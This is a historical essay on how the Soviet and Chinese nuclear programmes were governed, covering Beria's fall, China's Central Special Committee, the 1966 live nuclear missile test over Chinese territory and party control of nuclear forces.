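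Nikolai Shatalin, a party official, told the plenum that the Presidium had sent him to search Beria's office for papers of the First Chief Directorate. According to the minutes in *Beria is Condemned* (1953), he then said nothing about the papers and read out testimony about Beria's relations with women. The search shows that the men who now governed the country had to go through a prisoner's safes to find documents on their own atomic programme.

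The Central Committee left the hydrogen bomb out of its final resolution but included a claim that Beria had been a spy in Baku in 1919. Marxistarkiv's *Sovjetiska partiledningen om utrensningen av Berija* gives the resolution in Swedish. Secrecy may explain the omission, since the resolution went out to party organisations across the country. Prosecutors later accused Beria of weakening the country's defences, and the CIA guessed that this referred to atomic energy. A special court sentenced him to death in December, and he was shot on the 23rd with six associates.

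### The new ministry and the August test

The Presidium abolished the Special Committee at the same meeting where the officers arrested its chairman. A decree of the same date created the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately dull name, to run the Soviet nuclear industry. According to Wikipedia's *Ministry of Medium Machine Building*, it combined the First Chief Directorate, a sister directorate for guided missiles, and the MVD department that built the nuclear plants. The police thus lost the construction work as well as the chairmanship.

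Vyacheslav Malyshev became minister on 17 July. He was an industrial manager whom the new government had put in charge of the ministry of transport and heavy machine production in March. The bomb program now belonged, at least on paper, to an ordinary branch of government, under a minister who answered to the premier and had no police force.

Most of the people working on the bomb kept their jobs after Beria's arrest. Khariton remained in charge of design, and Kurchatov was still chairing the laboratory's scientific meetings at the end of 1954. All six men executed with Beria had worked with him in the security services. One of them, Pavel Meshik, had also sat on the commission that proposed Sarov as the site for KB-11. But Zavenyagin, who had a similar police background, succeeded Malyshev as minister in 1955. The new leaders probably spared the atomic managers because they needed them.

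They also wanted the bomb that Malenkov had complained about. In a speech that the British ambassador reported to London on 9 August (Gascoigne (1953), in *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union, A. Gascoigne*), Malenkov claimed that the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. The physicists did not test it until 12 August, when it exploded with a force of about 400 kilotons, the top of the range they had predicted.

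The change of management caused no obvious delay, but the final report was ready before the arrest, so the August test is little evidence of how well the new ministry worked. The next two years are a better guide, and the ministry's record in them was mixed. In November 1953 the government ordered a more powerful version of Sakharov's design, which he had announced too early. The physicists soon saw little promise in it, but the order stood until July 1955 and took up their time. The ministry did better with an older design, the "Tube", which a conference there agreed to drop in early 1954 after the theorists had shown that it could not work. That spring the physicists found a much better method, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate hydrogen stage, and they tested it successfully in November 1955.

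Custody of the finished weapons is harder to trace. After the arrest Makhnev urged the leaders to bring military commanders into atomic affairs, because Beria "in every way tried to prevent proximity to this weapon". Makhnev had reason to say this in the summer of 1953, when the army had just rescued the leadership, but it fits what is known of the project, which had kept its records and plants to itself since 1945. Most likely, the atomic organisation held the finished bombs under Beria, the new ministry inherited them, and the armed forces took over the stores in stages later in the decade. American custody also moved towards the armed forces, but there a law had kept the bombs from the generals, while the exclusion of Soviet generals seems to have depended largely on Beria.

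### How much the bomb had to do with it

Pavel Sudoplatov, who ran secret operations abroad for Beria's ministry, thought the atomic project was the main reason for Beria's fall, because its success had raised his standing with the few leaders who knew about it and they feared his growing prestige. As one of Beria's own officers, Sudoplatov had an interest in an explanation that blamed envy. Holloway, who had no such interest, also reports some anxiety that Beria might use, or threaten to use, the atomic bomb in a coup.

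On this reading, Beria was too dangerous to leave in place because he had both the police and the bomb. Torigian agrees that the atomic success made Beria formidable, but he puts more weight on the police and the files, and he is mainly interested in how the plotters won. Their policies hardly differed from Beria's, and they didn't win a fair vote. They arrested him first and consulted the Central Committee afterwards, without letting him speak. Under the party's rules, the Central Committee could expel a member only by a two-thirds majority, and every member had the right to be present when the party judged his conduct. The plotters also replaced the chief prosecutor with a more pliable one. All of this depended on the army's willingness to act illegally.

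Torigian's account suggests that the atomic post gave Beria little he could use in a struggle in Moscow, though Torigian does not argue that it was useless to him. The soldiers went for the Kremlin guards, the police buildings and the Moscow garrison, from which Beria could have hit back within hours. A bomb could not protect him from a dozen officers in the next room. To use one, or credibly threaten to, he would probably have needed an aircraft and a crew, which belonged to the armed forces.

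The other leaders plainly did not regard Beria's Special Committee, which ran the bomb project, as harmless. They did not know exactly what he had or where it was, and they abolished the committee on the day they arrested him. Bulganin, who also sat on the committee, told the plenum that Beria had threatened to remove ministers in a private talk just before one of its sessions. But the threat was about jobs, and it was frightening because Beria controlled the MVD.

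Beria's control of the atomic project probably gave his colleagues one more reason to remove him and gave him no way to stop them. Secrecy made his position worse, because colleagues who knew little about the weapon could not rule out their worst fears about it.

After Beria's fall the leaders went on cutting back the police. In February 1954 they placed state security under a committee, the KGB, instead of a ministry, because Kaganovich argued that the party could control a committee more closely. That control proved limited, and in 1964 the KGB played a decisive part in removing Khrushchev.

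## China's Central Special Committee and the two bombs, one satellite programme

Stalin's heirs let Beria hold the police and the bomb together in 1953. China's leaders never gave one man both. Senior members of the Communist Party ran the weapons programme themselves, through committees that answered to the party's chairman, Mao Zedong. Between 1955 and 1970 China built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite, an effort that Chinese writers call "two bombs, one satellite". (The Chinese word for "bomb" in the phrase also covers missiles, so some of them count the missile as one of the two.)

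When Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao asked him for help in building nuclear weapons. According to Zuoyue Wang's *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (2010), Khrushchev answered that China lacked the industry and the money and should rely on Soviet protection. On 15 January 1955 scientists spoke about atomic energy to almost the whole Chinese leadership, bringing uranium samples from a mine that prospectors had just found in the south. At the end of the meeting Mao decided to go ahead, partly because the United States had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China in the Korean War and again over Taiwan. He expected Soviet help but said China could also manage alone. Two weeks later the premier, Zhou Enlai, was more cautious, telling the government in his *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session* (1955) that China was far behind and would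 need Soviet technical assistance to catch up.

Many of the scientists China needed had trained in the West. Wang cites an estimate that 2,000 came home between 1949 and 1956, among them the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, whom the United States had detained as a suspected Communist. The party distrusted such people. Zhou tried to change this in January 1956 by telling a party conference that most intellectuals already belonged to the working class. Mao, in his own speech, said only that the party could no longer do without them. Wang concludes that scientists were treated better because they were useful. No rights protected this treatment, so the party could withdraw it.

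### Soviet help and its withdrawal

Moscow soon gave more than Khrushchev had offered. According to a Wilson Center briefing on Soviet policy, Soviet help covered uranium enrichment, plutonium extraction, warhead design and production, and missiles. China was not always ready for it. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw weapons research, admitted in a *Handwritten Letter from Nie Rongzhen to Zhou Enlai* (1957) that the government had no settled plan for its atomic industry, especially for the stages after uranium enrichment. Meanwhile, the Soviets were still working to an agreement from the year before.

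The first two Soviet missiles reached Beijing in December 1956. They were just copies of the German V-2, and Mao sent Qian to Moscow to ask for better ones (Erickson 2014, *China's space development history*). The Soviet Union then sent eleven missiles of a newer type and a hundred experts. In October 1957 it also signed an accord promising help with nuclear weapons.

Relations broke down within two years. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival Nationalist government, without preparing Moscow. It also failed to hand over a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. Khrushchev's government never sent the model atomic bomb it had promised for teaching. It suspended nuclear weapons aid on 20 June 1959, and all Soviet advisers had left by 24 August 1960. Chinese leaders had expected the withdrawal and had told technicians at the missile test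 base to learn everything they could before the advisers left. Seventeen days after the last advisers left, the base launched a Soviet missile with Chinese fuel, and in November it launched a Chinese-built copy.

### The decision to continue, 1961 to 1962

The advisers left during a famine that the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise within a few years, had done much to cause. Some leaders reasonably doubted that the economy could support advanced weapons at all. Even in July 1963, when the worst was over, the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) concluded that the programme was taking scarce scientific and technical resources from the rest of the economy.

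Mao sided with those who wanted to continue. A conference at Beidaihe in 1961 agreed to go on, and he approved its conclusion, but the argument lasted into the next year. According to Erickson, Foreign Minister Chen Yi declared in August 1962 that China should make advanced weapons "even with the last penny". Chen also told Nie that bombs and missiles would strengthen his position as foreign minister.

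The leadership protected weapons scientists from the famine and, to some extent, from politics. The navy and several military regions sent food to the missile academy for its scientific and technical staff only. Nie ruled that five-sixths of the academy's working hours should go to research, to limit the time taken by political meetings and manual labour. In 1961 he also stopped officials from expelling recruits over their political backgrounds.

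The party's Central Committee issued its main order on the atomic industry on 16 July 1961. It appears in full in the Wilson Center's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961). The recipient of the help was the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry under a name as dull as that of its Soviet counterpart. The committee gave it:

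- 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 directors and party secretaries of factories and mines, and 78 other officials, with a deadline of October for the officials
- a technical school from each of two other ministries, and first claim on students in certain university departments
- an experienced team of shaft-sinkers from the coal ministry
- several existing instrument and equipment factories, plus priority at others, which it could deal with directly
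- about 50 doctors and medical researchers, a trade union sanatorium, and beds in a Beijing hospital until it had built its own

The Central Committee also classed all the ministry's freight as military transport, to keep it secret and on time.

The numbers are small, which suggests that China was short of trained people. Stalin's 1945 decree had given Beria's committee general power to command other departments, whereas the Chinese leaders listed specific items that certain ministries had to hand over. The party's Organisation Department, which controlled officials' careers, had to transfer the officials.

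The medical clauses are also unlike anything in the 1945 decree. They show that the leaders considered radiation early on, but some veterans later said they were poorly protected and received poor care when they developed cancer.

### The Central Special Committee

By autumn 1962 the Second Ministry thought it could test a bomb in 1964, or in the first half of 1965 at the latest. To do so it needed materials and machinery from dozens of organisations it did not control. Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff, proposed a committee that could make them cooperate, and Mao approved it in November.

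Zhou chaired the fifteen-member Central Special Committee. Seven members were vice-premiers: Nie, Luo, He Long, Li Fuchun, Li Xiannian, Bo Yibo and Lu Dingyi. The other seven were ministers or senior defence officials. Li Fuchun ran the planning commission, Bo the economic commission and Li Xiannian the finance ministry, so the members could shift money, materials and people without persuading many outsiders.

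Two organisations did most of the work under the committee. The Second Ministry, whose minister Liu Jie was a member, made the uranium and built the bombs. Nie's defence science commission, founded in 1958, managed weapons research and testing, and reported to the Politburo and to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Wang, who draws on Evan Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors*, credits Nie more than anyone else with putting advanced weapons at the centre of Chinese science. Neither organisation could order the chemical or metal industries to drop other work, but the committee could, because the ministers responsible for those industries, or their superiors, sat on it. In 1962 and 1963, for example, Bo got the planners and the industrial ministries to organise supplies for the missile academy. By 1965, according to an official Chinese history that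 Erickson cites, China could meet more than 96 per cent of the missile industry's needs for materials.

Zhou's reach across the economy was similar to Beria's, but it came from his rank in the party and the government. Luo had the closest ties to the police of any member, having been minister of public security until 1959, but by 1962 he headed the general staff and someone else ran the police. Information was also shared more widely. Beria's circle had kept the hydrogen bomb secret even from a member of his own committee, while Zhou shared the business of the Chinese programme with fourteen colleagues who had power bases of their own.

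No court or elected body could inspect the work in either China or the Soviet Union, and Zhou's committee depended on Mao as completely as Beria's had depended on Stalin.

### Police at the weapons base

The secret police worked inside the programme but did not run it. The Second Ministry designed and built its bombs at Factory 221, on the Jinyintan grassland in the north-western province of Qinghai. Yin Shusheng, a former police official in the province, describes the base in *The Agony of Jinyintan* (2021), a translation of an article he wrote in 2012. The factory had a security bureau that outsiders did not know existed. Staff could not discuss their work with other units, and some units had to take separate routes to their workshops. Officials read the mail. Anyone who revealed a secret, usually by accident, could lose their job or be sent to a labour camp.

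The police had already cleared the area by force. In 1958 they arrested 734 people in Haiyan County, which had about 19,000 inhabitants, and accused them of plotting a rebellion under cover of wolf hunting. Most were Tibetan and Mongolian herders, and 631 belonged to hunting teams that the county police had helped to organise. Only 63 had a trial. Seventeen died under interrogation. That October officials began expelling 9,325 herders, most with two or three days' notice, and marched thousands of them to other counties.

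Yin writes that more than 400 people died on the way to one county and 304 on the way to another. The second number conflicts with his statement that 2,183 people set out and 879 arrived. It would fit if 1,879 had arrived, so a digit is probably missing. He puts only part of the blame on the base. The police arrested more than 49,000 people across Qinghai in 1958, after herders and farmers had revolted against collectivisation, and he treats the security of the base as an extra excuse. He learned all this in 1963 as a member of an official inquiry, whose members were told not to say whether anyone had done wrong.

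### The tests of 1964 and 1967

In April 1964 the Central Special Committee put General Zhang Aiping, one of its members, in command of the first test. He reported to Zhou from the test site over a direct telephone line, according to M. Taylor Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019), excerpted in ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*.

The committee met on 16 and 17 September to discuss the date of the test but left the choice to Mao. *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964) sets out three options: test between mid-October and early November, test in the spring of 1965 together with a bomb dropped from an aircraft, or delay on strategic grounds until China had more bases and was producing missile warheads. Mao chose the first, saying "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier".

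Zhou restricted knowledge of the date to eight people, though the limit cannot have been strict, because Zhang and his staff had to set the bomb off. He also gave the parts of the bomb code names, with the bomb itself called "Miss Qiu" and the tower her dressing table. On 11 October he told Mao and seven others in the *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964) that everything was ready. He let the team at the site choose a day between 15 and 20 October according to the weather. The general staff would handle air defence, and Liu Jie would handle secrecy and the movement of documents and equipment.

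China's first atomic bomb exploded on 16 October 1964. Unlike the first Soviet bomb, it used uranium-235, which surprised American intelligence analysts, who had reported a plutonium reactor in China the year before. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the uranium came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American analysts had not believed the plant had been running long enough to produce it.

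Soon afterwards Zhou passed on a plan for the next three years, and the programme kept to it. An aircraft dropped a bomb on 14 May 1965, a missile carried a live warhead in October 1966, and China exploded a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, thirty-two months after its first test. The committee had helped by settling priorities early. In December 1963 it ranked missile warheads above aircraft bombs, and in March 1965 the party put it in charge of missile development as well.

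The satellite took longer than the bombs. Mao had wanted one since 1958, and that year the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body, promised to launch it by October 1959, although its scientists knew this was impossible. In December 1964 Zhao Jiuzhang, a meteorologist with a German doctorate who led the academy's space research, gave Zhou a written proposal to try again using the new missiles. The Central Special Committee put the proposal into the national plan in May 1965, gave the academy the lead, and insisted that the satellite be more advanced than the first American and Soviet ones (Kulacki and Lewis, *A Place for One's Mat*, 2009).

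### The Cultural Revolution

In May 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign to smash what he saw as an entrenched bureaucracy. He relied on students and workers, who soon split into rival factions, and intellectuals were a main target. Under Stalin, Beria had run the atomic project and controlled much of the terror, so he could shield useful physicists from it. Zhou did not control the terror of the Cultural Revolution and could only bargain with the people who did.

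Members of his committee were persecuted too. Luo Ruiqing had already fallen from power in December 1965. Bo Yibo and Lu Dingyi went to prison, and He Long died in custody in 1969. Another member, the minister of chemical industry Gao Yang, described his treatment in a memoir excerpted in the Chinese history magazine Yanhuang Chunqiu (2010). In August 1966 a crowd of thousands denounced him for three days, six hours a day, with a board weighted by bricks hanging from his neck.

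The same issue has an account by Luo Shunchu, who ran Nie's commission from day to day. In 1966 students from an aeronautics institute camped outside the commission for 28 days, demanding that it hand over an official it had sent to their institute. Luo Shunchu told the official to say that all his orders came from Luo himself, so that the students would leave Nie alone. At a meeting on 8 October Mao's radical allies wanted to condemn Luo Shunchu as an enemy of the party. The military leaders refused, and the defence minister, Lin Biao, proposed suspending him instead. The account is Luo Shunchu's defence of his own conduct, but it shows that the radicals could remove a senior weapons official over a quarrel with students.

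In early 1967 the heads of the academy and of several industrial bureaus asked Zhou to put their organisations under military protection, because soldiers were among the few people the factions might respect. Zhou and Nie drafted the petition, and Mao approved it in March. The Soviet bomb project had moved in the opposite direction in 1953, when politicians transferred it from the police to a civilian ministry.

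Military control did not stop the killing. On 8 June 1968 members of a faction at the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, which made the missiles, beat Yao Tongbin to death. Yao had trained in Britain and led the ministry's research on materials. That year Zhou told the ministry's Military Control Committee to list the experts whom the state should protect, and he sent bodyguards to some scientists. According to a biography that Erickson cites, Qian Xuesen was one of only fifty in Beijing who received this protection. In 1961 the missile factories already employed more than 15,000 people.

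Zhao Jiuzhang did not survive either. He worked for the academy, which Zhou had tried and failed to protect. Radicals there drove him from his posts, and he killed himself in October 1968. In 2007 the director of the institute he had once led published an article suggesting foul play, but Kulacki and Lewis treat the death as suicide.

His satellite went up without most of its instruments. His replacement, a young engineer named Sun Jiadong, won Nie's support for a much simpler design that could do little more than play the opening of "The East Is Red", a song in praise of Mao. The scientists who had worked on the original objected without success. The satellite launched on 24 April 1970. The technicians had wanted to wait a few days for clear skies, but Zhou needed a success before he met leaders from Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam the next day.

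According to the official history of Nie's commission, China could have launched a satellite by the end of 1968 without the turmoil, and the disorder caused two failed tests of an intercontinental missile. These histories date from after Mao's death, when blaming his radical allies was convenient, and some of the missiles were very hard to build in any case. Still, other defence industries fared worse. Aircraft production had few protectors among the top leaders, and Erickson describes the damage to it as utter devastation.

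The worst documented persecution of weapons workers happened at Factory 221. A 1969 campaign there to "clean up class ranks" investigated and persecuted more than 80 per cent of the workshop and department heads and 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Over two years, interrogators persecuted more than 4,000 employees and tortured people to get confessions. More than 310 were injured or disabled, more than 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five. Yin takes these figures from Wang Jingheng's article about the base.

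Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked at the factory in the 1960s, gives similar totals in The Independent's *Plant 221*. He says about 4,000 people were detained and about 50 died, including some whom interrogators beat to death. He watched interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the leading scientists, who died a few days later. The agreement makes the totals more credible, though both men may have relied on the same internal review.

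In the purge at the Qinghai base from 1969, neither Zhou's lists nor military control protected most of the people who had built the bombs. Kulacki and Lewis write that Nie managed, with great difficulty, to limit the damage to the weapons organisations, including the base. That may be true of the first years, but it does not fit the later purge. The factory had produced both bombs by 1969, so we cannot tell from the purge whether terror on this scale would have delayed them.

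China later closed the factory and turned it into a patriotic attraction. The museum there leaves out the purge, and Wei says some former officials of the plant have urged him not to dwell on it.

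## China's live nuclear missile test of October 1966

On 27 October 1966 China fired a Dongfeng-2A missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. The missile took off from a base near Jiuquan in the Gobi desert and flew west over Gansu province into Xinjiang. Nine minutes after takeoff the warhead exploded in the air above the Lop Nur test site, 894 kilometres from the launch pad. According to Erickson, about 10,000 civilians lived under the flight path.

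China's leaders knew that the missile might fall on those people. How they dealt with the risk is good evidence of how Zhou Enlai's Central Special Committee treated people outside the weapons programme.

Most of the detail about the test comes from state-authorised Chinese histories. Kulacki's *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (2015) relies on them, but Kulacki warns that even researchers in China's weapons laboratories cannot see the original documents. American sources confirm the outline. The Nautilus Institute's *1966 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) includes the US Pacific Command's finding that a Dongfeng-2 had delivered a nuclear warhead. Time's *Red China* put the yield at 20 kilotons, while Chinese sources give 12.

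### Why the leaders wanted a live warhead

By May 1965 China could drop an atomic bomb from an aircraft, but American or Soviet fighters could easily have shot down its bombers. In a 2011 history translated by Kulacki, Tao Chun and Chen Huaiguo write that Western governments did not yet regard the Chinese bomb as a usable weapon, and that China's leaders feared American bases around the Pacific and Soviet troops in Mongolia. According to ThePrint, the plan that Zhou had passed on after the first explosion already set the missile test for 1966.

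At that point China had no suitable missile. The Dongfeng-2 flew less than 1,000 kilometres, and a radio system on the ground corrected its sideways drift. Engineers raised the engine's thrust from 40.5 to 45.5 tonnes and fitted inertial guidance, which steers a missile using onboard measurements of its movement. The new version, the Dongfeng-2A, had a range of 1,200 kilometres. *钱学森与中国导弹核武器的研制与试验* (Jiang 2025), a study of Qian Xuesen's part in the missile programme, gives the most detailed account of this work. Meanwhile the bomb designers made a smaller version of the 1964 device that could withstand the shaking, acceleration and heat of a missile flight.

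The Second Ministry at first proposed only "cold" flights, with no nuclear fuel in the warhead, and a separate "hot" explosion underground, and Zhou agreed. But in December 1965 the ministry's own bomb designers objected that an underground explosion could not show whether the warhead would work after a real flight. They wanted to fly a live warhead over the missile's full range, which crossed inhabited land, although they worried that the missile was not reliable enough.

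Nie Rongzhen replied that the idea needed careful thought. Zhou asked for several plans for the committee to compare. Nie's defence science commission then studied the options with the ministries and concluded that a live flight was the best test, because it came closest to how the army would use the weapon in war.

Kulacki treats the Central Special Committee's meeting on 11 March 1966 as the decision to go ahead, but by Jiang's account the committee gave only conditional approval. It ordered tests of the safety devices first and would decide on the live flight after seeing the results. Zhou told the missile builders to do everything they could to stop the missile falling on the way, and told the Second Ministry to make sure the warhead would not cause a nuclear explosion if it did. He also had the two ministries send teams into each other's institutes and factories, and had a separate defence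 industry office check that they complied.

At the end of the meeting Zhou admitted that the worst outcome would be a crime against the Chinese people. Tao and Chen write that nobody clapped and people left quietly. Their popular history may have dramatised the scene, but as an approved book it seems to have had little reason to invent Zhou's remark.

### Reducing the risk

If the missile failed, the warhead could fall on a town or explode before it reached the test site. The engineers' two main protections were a self-destruct system, which would blow up the missile in the air if something went wrong, and a lock on the arming mechanism, which was meant to prevent an early nuclear explosion. Erickson writes that these protected the flight "to some extent". Even a successful self-destruct would have scattered the warhead's material over the ground below. The 1964 device used uranium, and if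 the smaller version did too, the contamination would have been much less dangerous than contamination from plutonium.

Compartmentalisation made the work harder. The bomb had a higher classification than the missile, so the missile designers could tell the bomb designers about their work but were told nothing in return. They were responsible for carrying the warhead safely, yet had to design the nose section without seeing the warhead or knowing its dimensions. It took a senior figure, Qian, to get an exception. He raised the problem with his superiors, who allowed a few of the missile designers into the assembly workshop. In the summer of 1965 fourteen of them went to Factory 221, where they found that the warhead fitted with ten millimetres to spare on every side and that they only had to move some cables.

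The preparatory flights went as follows:

| Date | Flight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 1965 | First Dongfeng-2A | Success |
| Following two months | Seven more Dongfeng-2As | Six successes, one failure |
| 7 October 1966 | Test of the self-destruct system | Success |
| 13 and 16 October 1966 | Two "cold" flights | Both successes |

Erickson, following an official Chinese history, reports that all eight flights in 1964 and 1965 succeeded. He may be counting a different set of flights from Jiang, since his count includes the older version of the missile. Jiang's figures are less flattering, which is a reason to believe them.

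On 20 October Zhou called the committee together and asked whether the self-destruct system would work. Qian and Li Jue, a vice-minister of the Second Ministry, told him that they had simulated it many times and had recently blown up a real missile. Qian added that the chance of the missile falling near Liuyuan, a town in western Gansu, was six in 100,000. He said this made the test safer than the Dutch airliner that had taken Zhou to Africa.

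Qian's figure covers only the chance of hitting one town, which is narrower than the risk that mattered. One of the eleven flights in the table failed, so the live missile's chance of failing somewhere was perhaps one in ten, or lower if the engineers had fixed the cause. A failure would most likely have dropped the warhead on empty desert, and the lock would probably have prevented a nuclear explosion. But the engineers had destroyed a missile in flight only once, which is little evidence for a system that had to work the first time it was needed. The airliner is also a poor comparison, because Zhou had chosen to board it.

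The two men who vouched for the safety devices were also leading the work on the missile and the bomb. Qian was the technical head of the test and a vice-minister of the ministry that built the missile. They may have been entirely honest with Zhou, but everyone he could ask had a stake in going ahead.

### The launch

Nie flew to Jiuquan on 25 October to take charge, and that evening the commanders briefed him. He approved moving the missile and the warhead to the test position the next morning. At five in the morning on the 27th, the base asked for permission to fuel the missile. Zhou gave it over a direct telephone line from Beijing, telling the crew to launch "safely and on time", according to Xinmin Evening News (2019). Half an hour before the launch, all the ground staff except the crew left for a safe area.

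Seven men stayed in an underground control room just over 100 metres from the pad. PLA Daily (2021), the army's newspaper, reports that they expected to die if the launch failed. One of them, Xu Hong, had asked Nie to have the party admit him as a member after his death and take his pay as his dues. The room was sealed and only a few square metres, and the men found it hard to breathe. Tong Lianjie, who had been ill for days, pressed the launch button just after nine o'clock. The story appeared on the party's hundredth anniversary and is meant to inspire, but the danger it describes is credible, because a missile full of alcohol and liquid oxygen could easily have killed the men if it had exploded on the pad.

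The warhead exploded at 9:09:14, at a height of 569 metres according to Our China Story's *China's first nuclear-armed missile successfully detonated*. Jiang writes that the yield matched the design. A week later Nie went to Lop Nur and saw ground that the heat had turned to glass.

A different story has circulated in the United States, where a journalist wrote in November 2014 that Red Guards, the young radicals of the Cultural Revolution, had launched the missile, perhaps without authorisation. Kulacki traced this to a case study of Chinese nuclear command, whose only source for the claim was an extract from Nie's memoirs. But the extract describes a careful process that ended with approval from Mao and Zhou. Red Guards did threaten the test by seizing trains all over China, and managers in Qinghai begged Zhou to keep them off the train that would carry the warhead.

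The radicals attacked Luo Shunchu at Nie's commission on 8 October, the day after the self-destruct trial. This may have made the leaders less willing to wait, since they could have lost the staff or the warhead during a delay of a few months. No document shows that they reasoned this way, and the plan for a test in 1966 was already two years old.

Mao's role is hard to determine. Kulacki writes that Mao and Zhou authorised the test, but Jiang's account of the meetings does not mention Mao. Zhou asked the questions about safety, and Nie was the most cautious of the senior officials. Mao could have stopped the test at any time and evidently chose not to.

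### Live missile tests by the Soviet Union and the United States

Writers have made several claims about how unusual the Chinese test was. Erickson calls it the world's second test of a live warhead on a missile. That is too low a count, because both superpowers had flown live warheads on missiles before 1966. The closest comparisons are these:

| | Soviet Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
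| Date | 2 February 1956 | 6 May 1962 | 27 October 1966 |
| Missile | R-5M | Polaris, from a submarine | Dongfeng-2A |
| Distance | About 1,200 km | About 1,900 km | 894 km |
| Yield | About 0.3 kilotons | About 600 kilotons | 12 kilotons |
| Path | Over land, towards the Aral Sea | Over the Pacific | Over land, to Lop Nur |

The Soviet test was the real precedent because it also sent a live warhead over the country's own land, though with about a fortieth of the Chinese yield. In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union again fired live warheads over its own territory, this time to explode at high altitude over Kazakhstan, and some had yields of about 300 kilotons. So even flying a powerful warhead over a country's own people was not unique to the Chinese test. Erickson's claim would be right if it meant that China was the second country to do this.

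Xinmin Evening News claims instead that China was the fastest to get from its first nuclear explosion to a missile with a live warhead, taking two years and eleven days against thirteen years for the United States and six for the Soviet Union. The newspaper dates the American test to 1958, when rockets carried warheads almost straight up from an island in the Pacific, and puts the Soviet one in 1955, a few months too early. China was much faster on any of these dates, but it started later and had Soviet missiles to copy.

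In July 1962 an American Thor missile with a live warhead malfunctioned on its pad at Johnston Island in the Pacific, and the safety officer triggered its self-destruct system. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium contaminated the launch site. The same outcome over Gansu would have left radioactive material near people's homes.

Kulacki argues that China's leaders had no workable alternative to a flight over their own territory, because they could not fire over the open ocean as the Americans had. This is right if a live flight was necessary. But the United States flew only one strategic missile from launch to nuclear explosion, and afterwards relied on separate tests of missiles and warheads, which is roughly what the Second Ministry had first proposed for China. Separate tests would have given China less confidence in its new weapon, but they would not have put the people of Liuyuan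 in danger from a nuclear warhead.

China had also refused to join the 1963 treaty in which its rivals, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, so the ban did not apply to it.

### The people under the flight path

The seven men in the control room knew what might happen to them, but it is much less clear what anyone in Liuyuan knew. Jiang describes the safety debate down to individual meetings, and Xinmin Evening News describes the withdrawal of the ground crew, but neither mentions a warning to residents or an evacuation. Officials in a secret programme could easily have moved some people or given them a false explanation. If they did, these accounts leave out something that would reflect well on the organisers.

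The treatment of soldiers at Lop Nur, where the warhead exploded, suggests that telling residents was not a priority. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Bomb is Back* that support soldiers there were never informed about radiation, probably because of secrecy, and so faced serious hazards. He also thinks that a well-known estimate of at least 190,000 deaths from fallout around the site is probably far too high, because the largest bombs exploded higher up than outsiders had assumed. The Chinese government could have corrected the estimate years ago by publishing the heights.

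The leaders took safety seriously. Nie's caution led to more study, the committee made the live flight depend on the results of other tests, and Zhou questioned the engineers a week before the launch. These steps probably made a disaster less likely. Some of them also protected the programme, since a missile that fell on a town would have been both a crime and a failed test.

But Zhou and his colleagues decided how much risk the people under the missile's path should bear, and nobody represented those people. In an open system, someone might have asked why the missile had to carry a live warhead, or why the odds covered only one town. No outsider in China could have learned of the plan and asked such questions. The engineers' doubts were about whether the missile would work, and after it had flown three times without a failure that October, they had little reason to press those doubts.

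Some details of the test are still secret. Jiang's article, published 59 years after the test, has hash signs in place of the distances by which the warhead missed its target.

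## Who commands China's nuclear forces and holds the warheads

After the missile test of October 1966, China had a nuclear weapon that its army could fire. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission has kept both the authority to order a launch and custody of the warheads until a launch is ordered.

China's army belongs to the Communist Party. Mao said in 1938 that the party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the party. The party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, normally with the same members, but the party sets the state commission's policy. The party's leader usually chairs both, as Xi Jinping does now. Under what officials call the "chairman responsibility system", the chairman has the last word on military matters, and the other members advise him and carry out his decisions.

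The party also has a political commissar in each unit, who holds the same rank as the commander and deals with party membership, discipline, promotions and morale. The two settle important matters together in the unit's party committee. Commissars are army officers, unlike "Beria's representatives" at the Soviet nuclear plants, who had a similar job but were policemen.

China's leadership founded the missile force as a separate service in July 1966, under the name Second Artillery, and it became the Rocket Force at the end of 2015. It answers directly to the Central Military Commission, so the regional commanders, who control most of the army's troops, have no authority over the missiles.

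### Keeping nuclear decisions in the party's hands

The secrecy around the first test in 1964 is an early example. Zhou Enlai allowed only eight people to know the date: the members of the Politburo's Standing Committee (the party's innermost circle), the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, and Peng Zhen, who led the party in Beijing. ThePrint's excerpt from Fravel's *Active Defense* treats the list as a sign of party control, which seems right, since only the two vice-chairmen were on it because of a military post, and that was also a party post.

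The same circle set the policy on using the bomb. Zhou began drafting China's public statement five days before the test. He first heard from the foreign ministry, the Central Special Committee and the general staff, but a newspaper editor, a deputy foreign minister and a propaganda official helped him write the text. The statement promised that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Fravel argues that the promise has bound the armed forces ever since, because military leaders may plan how to fight within the policy but may not change it. A 1996 textbook on the missile force's strategy mentions "no first use" eighteen times. It allows a nuclear counterattack only after a nuclear attack on China, and only on the commission's order.

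In a talk to military officers in May 1965, a week after the second test, Zhou described how the leaders had divided up the decisions (*Politburo Talk by Zhou Enlai*, 1965). Mao had decided to go ahead, reasoning that China would face criticism whatever it did. The Central Special Committee and the commanders at the site then chose the day, in consultation with Zhou and Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff. Luo fell from power seven months later, and the missile test took place without him in 1966.

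### Where the warheads are

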